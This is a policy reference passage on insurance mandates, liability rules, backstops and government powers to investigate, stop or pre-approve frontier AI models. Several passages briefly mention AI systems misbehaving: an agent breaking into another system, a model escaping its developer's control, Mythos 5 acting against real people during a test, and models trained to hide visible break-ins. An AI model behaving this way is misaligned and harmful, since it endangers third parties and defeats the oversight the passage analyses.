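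Few ordinary insurers would offer the cover that the narrow mandate requires, so Trout suggests that the government encourage developers to form their own mutual, which would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. The government could also threaten to set up a *joint underwriting association* if developers failed to form a mutual. This is a pool through which insurers share a risk that they would otherwise refuse. Trout expects the pool to charge more and prevent somewhat less harm than a mutual. Either would probably have a monopoly, which Trout thinks favours investment in safety.

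### Prices and capital

Insurers have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of satellite losses, and that they need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover, but that price could still be inaccurate.

Trout's comparison of insurers during COVID-19 is better evidence. Life insurers had long included epidemics in their models and coped fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses, partly because they believed their policies excluded pandemics and courts ruled that some did not. The contrast supports Trout's view that insurers fail mainly with risks they have not thought of. If so, a mandate to cover specific, named catastrophes should work better than one to cover "AI liability" in general.

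The government could also require insurers to consider disasters before they happen. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* points out that the US terrorism insurance programme already requires insurers to quantify scenarios they have never seen. A similar requirement for AI could help insurers estimate how much a particular disaster would cost, though it would probably help less with estimating how likely the disaster is.

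Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI risks in ways that make developers safer. Trout accepts that it will be hard to tell careful developers from careless ones, but argues that even crude prices can help. That is a reason to expect less risky activity, but not the better risk assessment that Weil argues insurance would bring.

A shortage of capital may be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of data. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle a single copyright case. The $10 billion policy in the example would be more than 30 times OpenAI's reported cover.

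Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of about 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. A $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year even if the same rates applied.

Weil argues that if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford its premium, the system is working. This is a good argument if the premium is high because the developer is dangerous. But if insurers don't have the money to cover anyone, a careful developer would have to stop as well. Trout calls halting all AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory".

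Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from other investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to maintain a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence. The investors' money would sit in a separate fund, so it would be available after a disaster even if the insurer went bankrupt. But Trout and colleagues note that setting the money aside makes the bonds expensive, and that they provide only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber market. Investors would also know much less about a model than its developer does, so somebody would still have to assess the model before investors could price the bond.

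An insurer may also underprice the risk to win business. Suppose the true chance of a $10 billion claim is 1 per cent a year, but an insurer charges as if it were 0.1 per cent. It collects about $10 million a year towards claims when it needs $100 million. The probability that it gets through a decade without a claim is

0.99^10 ≈ 90%

so the underwriter who made the mistake would probably have been promoted for it. Weil says underpricing is a loss that insurers "eat", but with rare disasters the loss may come much too late to correct anybody's behaviour. Trout's requirement for a high financial rating would help, because a rating agency could object before a claim arrived. A monopoly would also remove the pressure to undercut rivals.

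### Who would control a mutual?

A mutual seems open to capture because the companies it must assess would own it. Trout replies that no single member would control the board, and that members would watch one another because they would share the losses. Suppose five developers share losses equally through a mutual, and one causes a $10 billion loss. Each would pay $2 billion, so the other four would bear $8 billion of the loss and have good reason to find out what the fifth is doing.

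However, the developer that caused the loss also pays only $2 billion of it, so the mutual would have to charge riskier members more or refuse to cover unsafe practices. The argument about the board is also weaker when all the members want the same thing. One developer may want strict rules for its rivals, but all five might oppose a rule that delayed every new model by six months. Independent directors and published assessments could make this kind of capture easier to resist and detect.

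Members might also use safety rules to keep out a competitor. Trout says insurers are already exempt from much of US federal competition law, but not from its ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. A new developer might still struggle to prove that an expensive requirement was arbitrary.

High premiums could shut out small firms even without a conspiracy. Trout would limit the mandate to frontier developers, but says that if it applied to smaller firms too, the required cover could rise with their activity. King found that the FRONTIER Act lets a start-up with a powerful model but no sales avoid the strictest duties, and measuring activity by revenue would create the same gap here. Computing power would be a better measure, though still a rough one.

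Another worry is that lawmakers will regulate less if they think insurers have solved the problem. Trout calls this "very warranted", but argues that private and public rules can support each other. Car insurers, for example, lobbied for laws requiring airbags. Insurers might also lobby against laws that increased their customers' liability. Trout cites a study of American lawsuit reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence that the insurance lobby had a large influence.

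### What would developers be liable for?

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned California's advisers that insurance "likely will not work without liability". If victims had to prove carelessness and courts rarely found it, an insurer could charge a dangerous developer a low premium and still make a profit.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers *strictly liable* for catastrophic harm, meaning that they would have to pay for it however careful they had been. The harms include 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. One event, or harm that builds up over a year, can meet most of the numerical thresholds.

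Victims could recover the full amount from any frontier developer that had contributed to the model, and that developer could then seek shares from the others. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving any version of it for five years. Insurers would find this liability hard to price because neither they nor the developer could monitor every copy.

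The model bill does not require developers to carry insurance, so victims of a $1 trillion disaster could win in court and still recover very little. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes combining strict liability with compulsory insurance. Victims of such a disaster could sue only the developers, whose liability would be capped.

A limit on liability would make the insurance cheaper but weaken incentives. If liability stopped at $10 billion in the earlier example, the developer's own $40 billion would be safe. The safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would then save the insurer and the developer $5 million a year between them instead of $25 million. Trout thinks a high enough limit would do little harm, because beyond some point extra damages may have little effect on safety.

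According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), a bill in Illinois would instead protect frontier developers from civil liability when someone uses their models to cause a catastrophe, including one that kills or seriously injures 100 people. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), sets out requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports, which a developer could satisfy by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. If developers had this protection, compulsory liability insurance would have almost no catastrophe claims to cover.

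### Beyond the policy limit

*Shared residual liability* would make every frontier developer help pay for damage that the responsible company could not cover, much as American nuclear operators contribute after an accident at any reactor. If four other developers each had to pay up to $10 billion, the money available for the $1 trillion disaster would rise from $50 billion to as much as $90 billion, leaving at least $910 billion unpaid. The larger benefit would be that each developer had a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, though it could act on this only if developers could inspect one another, which a mutual insurer would make easier. Developers might also struggle to pay if the disaster destroyed investors' confidence in the whole industry.

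Weil also proposes *punitive damages*, which go beyond the victim's loss, after a near miss. The Institute for Law & AI explains that courts would apply them when a system caused a modest harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe. This would make the developer pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

In the earlier example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving $950 billion unpaid amounts to an expected $950 million a year. If near misses have a 10 per cent chance of occurring each year, the damages needed to match that are

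$950 million / 0.10 = $9.5 billion

which the developer could pay. If they have only a 1 per cent chance, the damages would have to be $95 billion, more than the developer owns. As the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges, liability deals badly with uninsurable risks that rarely give a warning.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises several other objections. Using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts would also have to guess how closely a small harm was connected to a much larger danger. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, one jury might treat the incident as a theft of credentials, while another might treat it as a near-disaster. Developers might then decide that spending on lawyers would protect them better than spending on safeguards.

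Developers could prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely, for instance by training a model to avoid small, visible break-ins. A reply in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this danger and proposes concentrating damages on harms whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is the right principle, but courts would need good technical evidence to apply it.

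Near-miss damages could also make compulsory insurance harder to provide. An insurer that might owe $9.5 billion after a minor break-in would charge far more or try to exclude such damages. Trout and colleagues note that limiting punitive damages would make liability more insurable, though Weil, one of those colleagues, wants to expand them.

A government *backstop* would instead promise public money for losses above a certain level. It would help to compensate victims, but it could weaken developers' incentives if it covered losses they would otherwise pay themselves. Suppose the government paid everything above the insurer's $10 billion. The developer would keep its $40 billion, so its incentives would be the same as if its liability were limited to $10 billion. CSIS would therefore use public money only after the industry's, and cites a possible design with about $500 million of private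 cover followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American terrorism backstop, for which insurers pay nothing in advance, has created moral hazard.

A backstop also needs a clear definition of the disasters it covers. CSIS points out that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. It wants the law to specify which failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. Otherwise, years of lawsuits could delay money meant to prevent a wider economic crisis.

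Even without a formal promise, the government would face pressure to help victims or rescue an important industry. Trout's 2024 proposal would charge developers for this implicit protection through a compulsory fee on each large training run. In the example, a fee covering the unpaid part of the risk would be $950 million a year. Unlike the threat of damages, the fee would influence a developer's decisions even about disasters that would leave nobody alive to sue.

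The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. It would pay people more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If experts expect 10 per cent of their colleagues to put a risk at 1 in 100 but 25 per cent do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do so. Developers would still want to understate their own risk, so the government could ignore each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Trout admits that the method needs more testing, and honest experts could still all be wrong.

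### Has any legislature taken this up?

No legislature appears to have taken up compulsory insurance for frontier developers, although the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require it. Weil says Congress would have to amend the FRONTIER Act to connect verification to insurance. Trout's mandate would need further provisions to name the catastrophes, create an insurer large enough to cover them and bar captive insurers.

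## What can a public authority do that private assessors and insurers cannot?

A system of licensed verifiers would need a government to catch the lenient ones, and compulsory insurance would leave a government to judge the disasters too large for any insurance policy to cover. A public authority can also force a company to hand over evidence, and it can order the company to stop.

### Getting evidence

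METR could study OpenAI's agents because OpenAI invited it. A court or legislature doesn't need an invitation, because it can issue a *subpoena*, a legal order to testify or produce documents. Before the November 2026 elections, House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI that would have this power if they won control of the chamber, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A subpoena would also help with the problem raised by the dismissals at OpenAI, which is that an engineer who talks freely to an evaluator may break a company rule. Answering a subpoena is obeying the law, so the company would find it much harder to justify dismissing an engineer for it.

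Governments also have secret information about threats. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a criminal group plans to attack one make of water-treatment controller. A government tester could check whether a new model helps with that attack, which a private evaluator would probably never think to try. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, predicts that private verifiers would find classified information more cumbersome to obtain than a government agency would. However, outsiders cannot check a conclusion that rests on secret evidence.

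A government can require competing companies to report their worst numbers, which they rarely volunteer. In its yearly *data call* on terrorism insurance, the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate what they would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware hits a large cloud provider. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI disasters. They cite estimates that more than 700 companies took part in the Treasury's 2017 data call, whereas 57 joined an exercise at Lloyd's in 2023. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

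Adding up the insurers' answers can reveal a problem that no single insurer would see. Suppose 20 insurers each expect to lose $300 million from one faulty model update, and each counts on the same reinsurer to pay half. The government would see that the reinsurer would owe $3 billion in total. The exercise would still leave out uninsured losses.

### Harms that private bodies overlook

An insurer can do its job and still ignore a harm that never leads to a claim. Suppose an AI pricing tool overcharges ten million people by $5 each. The total harm is $50 million, but most people would never notice, and few would sue over $5. A lawyer could combine their claims if someone spotted the pattern and the customers' contracts allowed it. A consumer protection agency could demand the pricing records and sue for the whole amount.

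Courts also struggle to put a price on some harms. If a chatbot sends thousands of voters to the wrong polling station, the error might change the result of a close election, but no voter has lost a sum that a court could easily award as damages. An insurer that will never have to pay for such harm has little reason to measure it, and an auditor would look for it only if the standard mentioned it.

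*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sorts cross-border harms by their complexity and how quickly someone must respond. Private insurance works best where the victims and their losses are easy to identify, as with a chatbot's wrong answer, and worst for complex harms that build up slowly across many countries, which Tran compares to environmental damage.

Many private checks also miss models used only inside a company, because there are no customers to ask for certificates or report faults. The FRONTIER Act, the House of Representatives bill that would license verifiers, would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal models, normally every three months. This would be more than most outsiders get now. But the developers would write the summaries, so the department would learn only about risks the developers had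 recognised.

### Who may accept a risk for everyone else?

Suppose a model would speed up medical research enough to save 2,000 lives a year, but would also add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected deaths are

10,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000 a year

so on average the model saves more people than it kills. A reasonable person could still refuse the trade, because the people who might die have not agreed to it, or because a pandemic would do damage that a count of deaths leaves out.

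A developer, verifier or insurer can calculate the risks, but none of them has a good claim to decide on the public's behalf which risks are acceptable. A minister may not decide more wisely, but has to defend the decision in public, and voters can remove the government. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The first is the need to define which harms matter and which risks are acceptable.

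### What three public bodies can demand

| Body | What it can legally demand | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Nothing yet; developers give it access voluntarily | Tested frontier models and their safeguards, sometimes before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Nothing; developers choose whether to submit models | Evaluated models that developers submitted before release |
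| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to general-purpose models, including source code | Coordinated the code of practice for general-purpose AI |

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has by far the strongest powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As far as is known, the Commission has not yet forced a model off the market.

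The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a new British regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. The group thinks AISI has world-class technical skills but is cut off from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview illustrates both points. In spring 2026, Mythos became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. If every step were equally hard and allowed only one try, this would require a success rate of about 96 per cent per step, since

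0.96^32 ≈ 27%

A model with a 90 per cent chance of completing each step would finish only about 3 per cent of its runs. A fairly small gain in reliability per step can therefore turn a model that almost never completes an attack into one that often does, and short tests would hardly reveal the change. With only ten runs, however, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent.

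Anthropic had already announced that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, so the institute's contribution was to measure the hazard independently and tell the government. It could not have ordered Anthropic to change anything. In May, ministers promised to press ahead with a bill to tighten cybersecurity rules for critical infrastructure. According to MLex's *UK cybersecurity reform imposing tighter rules to feature in new legislative agenda* (2026), the responsible department pointed to the institute's work on Mythos and GPT-5.5. The bill was already before parliament, so the institute's finding did not prompt it, though it may have added urgency.

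In its later exercise with Mythos 5, the institute also found a hazard that nobody had planned to test for, but only because it accidentally let the model act against real people.

### Eighteen days in June

The US government has already used a law written for other purposes to stop a frontier model. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone.

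Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic believed a narrow jailbreak had prompted the directive, and said the jailbreak had revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The American government and AISI had both helped test Fable's safeguards before release. According to Sexton, the warning came from another company and went to officials who had not taken part in those tests.

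The department lifted the controls after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says Anthropic had added more safeguards, but Sexton notes that the administration never explained what had made the models safe.

The government could act fast, which matters in an emergency, but without a published standard, other developers could not tell what would get their models banned. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that after Anthropic's experience such requests are voluntary in name only.

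### Two bills with different stop powers

The FRONTIER Act and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would each replace this improvised power with a legal process. Politico published the draft bill in October 2026.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, after the Commerce Department petitions it |
| When a court reviews the case | After a final order | Before any stop |
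| How much the court defers | It can overturn an order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | Not at all |
| What the government can stop | Development, release or internal use | Release or use |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary judgement that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if there was no time. If the order arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, which the Commerce Department itself would run, and the Secretary would have to rule by 10 April. The order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

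Breaking an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might prefer to pay. The threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably deter its executives more.

The bill would also protect developers by making this process the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But it would not have fully solved the problem Anthropic faced in June, because courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear claims that the law was unconstitutional. If the Secretary wrongly stopped a model for 18 days and then withdrew the order, no court would rule on whether the evidence had justified it.

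Anthropic's draft bill makes a wrongful stop much less likely. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that, to justify a stop, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage are the same as in the FRONTIER Act. No other agency could suspend a model.

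Safety advocates object that the draft makes a justified stop much harder too. The court would have to consider how a stop would harm the developer, users and the public, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

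How much that omission matters depends on the size of the danger. Suppose that shutting down a popular model costs its developer and users $2 billion a month, that a court needs a month to decide, and that the danger, if real, would do $100 billion of damage in that month. Stopping the model first is worthwhile if the probability p that the danger is real satisfies

p × $100 billion > $2 billion

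which means any p above 2 per cent. If the danger would do only $1 billion of damage, stopping first would cost more than it saved even if the disaster were certain. The FRONTIER Act's order of events therefore suits very large dangers, while Anthropic's makes more sense for property damage close to the bills' threshold of $1 billion.

Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass a new law whenever changes in the technology made the old one outdated. Anthropic called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it.

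### Should models need approval before release?

An emergency order works only if somebody notices the danger in time. *Approval regulation* instead keeps a product off the market until its maker has tested it and a public body has accepted the results, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. Sexton argues that frontier models should have to pass a compulsory review before release, and mainly criticises the FRONTIER Act for never requiring anyone, public or private, to decide before release whether to block a model.

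The argument is strongest for models with downloadable weights, because no order can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. It is also strong for biological weapons, where waiting for evidence of harm could mean waiting for an outbreak.

The case for approval before release is weaker for models that a developer can withdraw. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) warn in *An FDA for AI?* that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and the possible harms are so uncertain. Unlike a pill, an AI agent changes after approval as soon as somebody connects it to a new tool, so its approval could go out of date as quickly as an audit. Approval before release would also not cover models used only inside a company.

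Requiring pre-approval would also delay releases. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, a model released after an eight-month review could handle tasks only a quarter as long as the newest models could. Greater safety might justify that delay, but Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, doubts that approval would make models safer. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that officials could use the approval process to punish companies they dislike.

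*Certified Safe* (2024) favours seriously considering approval regulation, but lists several steps governments should pursue before applying it to frontier models. This is sensible, because an approval body without enough experts would have to choose between long delays and careless approvals.

### Where public oversight does badly

CAISI has a budget of $15 million. In six months METR, a non-profit, raised commitments worth almost five times as much. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, but CAISI would still have to compete with AI companies for the few specialists.

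Legislation is also slow. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The government's legislative programme still contained no separate AI bill in May 2026 (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Ministers did not propose letting the government inspect AI companies and test their systems until October, when they put forward a clause to be added to the cybersecurity bill. By then, Mythos had completed the institute's simulated attack, and Fable had been released, withdrawn and made available again.

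Political pressure is harder to measure. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon when the Commerce Department stopped its models, and Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities, faced no such order. This does not prove retaliation, since officials may have had good but secret reasons to worry about the jailbreak. But nobody outside the government can rule retaliation out. In August the administration also declined to publish its "voluntary framework" for frontier models.

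Public bodies can also become too close to the companies they oversee. AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. After the June stop, Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its models before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Such a scale would be useful, but if the government adopts it, the companies will have helped define how serious their own failures are.

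National borders limit every government's reach. Tran gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model with downloadable weights. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local courts can pursue the company, but it is unclear whether the American developer is responsible. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain's proposed clause would cover AI companies anywhere in the world. Fining one with no staff or property in Britain would still be difficult. A powerful country's decisions, by contrast, affect people abroad who had no vote, as when the US government acted and customers around the world lost Fable.

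Secrecy also keeps a government's findings from many people who could use them. If the jailbreak that worried officials in June also worked on other companies' models, those companies' engineers needed to know how. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, so most outsiders would see only redacted versions. A government could reduce the problem by warning affected developers privately and publishing later, as anyone else who finds a flaw can.

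### Who should handle which hazard?

The four hazards from the start of this reference call for different combinations of public and private work.

| Hazard | Best placed to find it | Best placed to assess it | Best placed to enforce | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about a fare | Customers | The airline or its insurer | A small-claims court or tribunal | Customers notice the loss, complaints are easy to count, and money repairs nearly all the harm |
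| Biased hiring tool | Researchers who send matched applications | An independent auditor with the employer's records | An anti-discrimination agency, through the courts | One rejection looks ordinary, and few applicants know enough to sue |
| Agent that breaks into another system | The developer's and the victim's security teams | An outside evaluator with a legal right to the logs | A public authority that can restrict internal models, with courts to make the developer pay | The victim has no contract with the developer, and the model may never go on sale |
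| Help with a biological weapon | A government testing body, working with the developer | Government experts with access to classified information | A public authority that can block release | There are no claims to learn from, the threat information is secret, and money cannot undo the harm |
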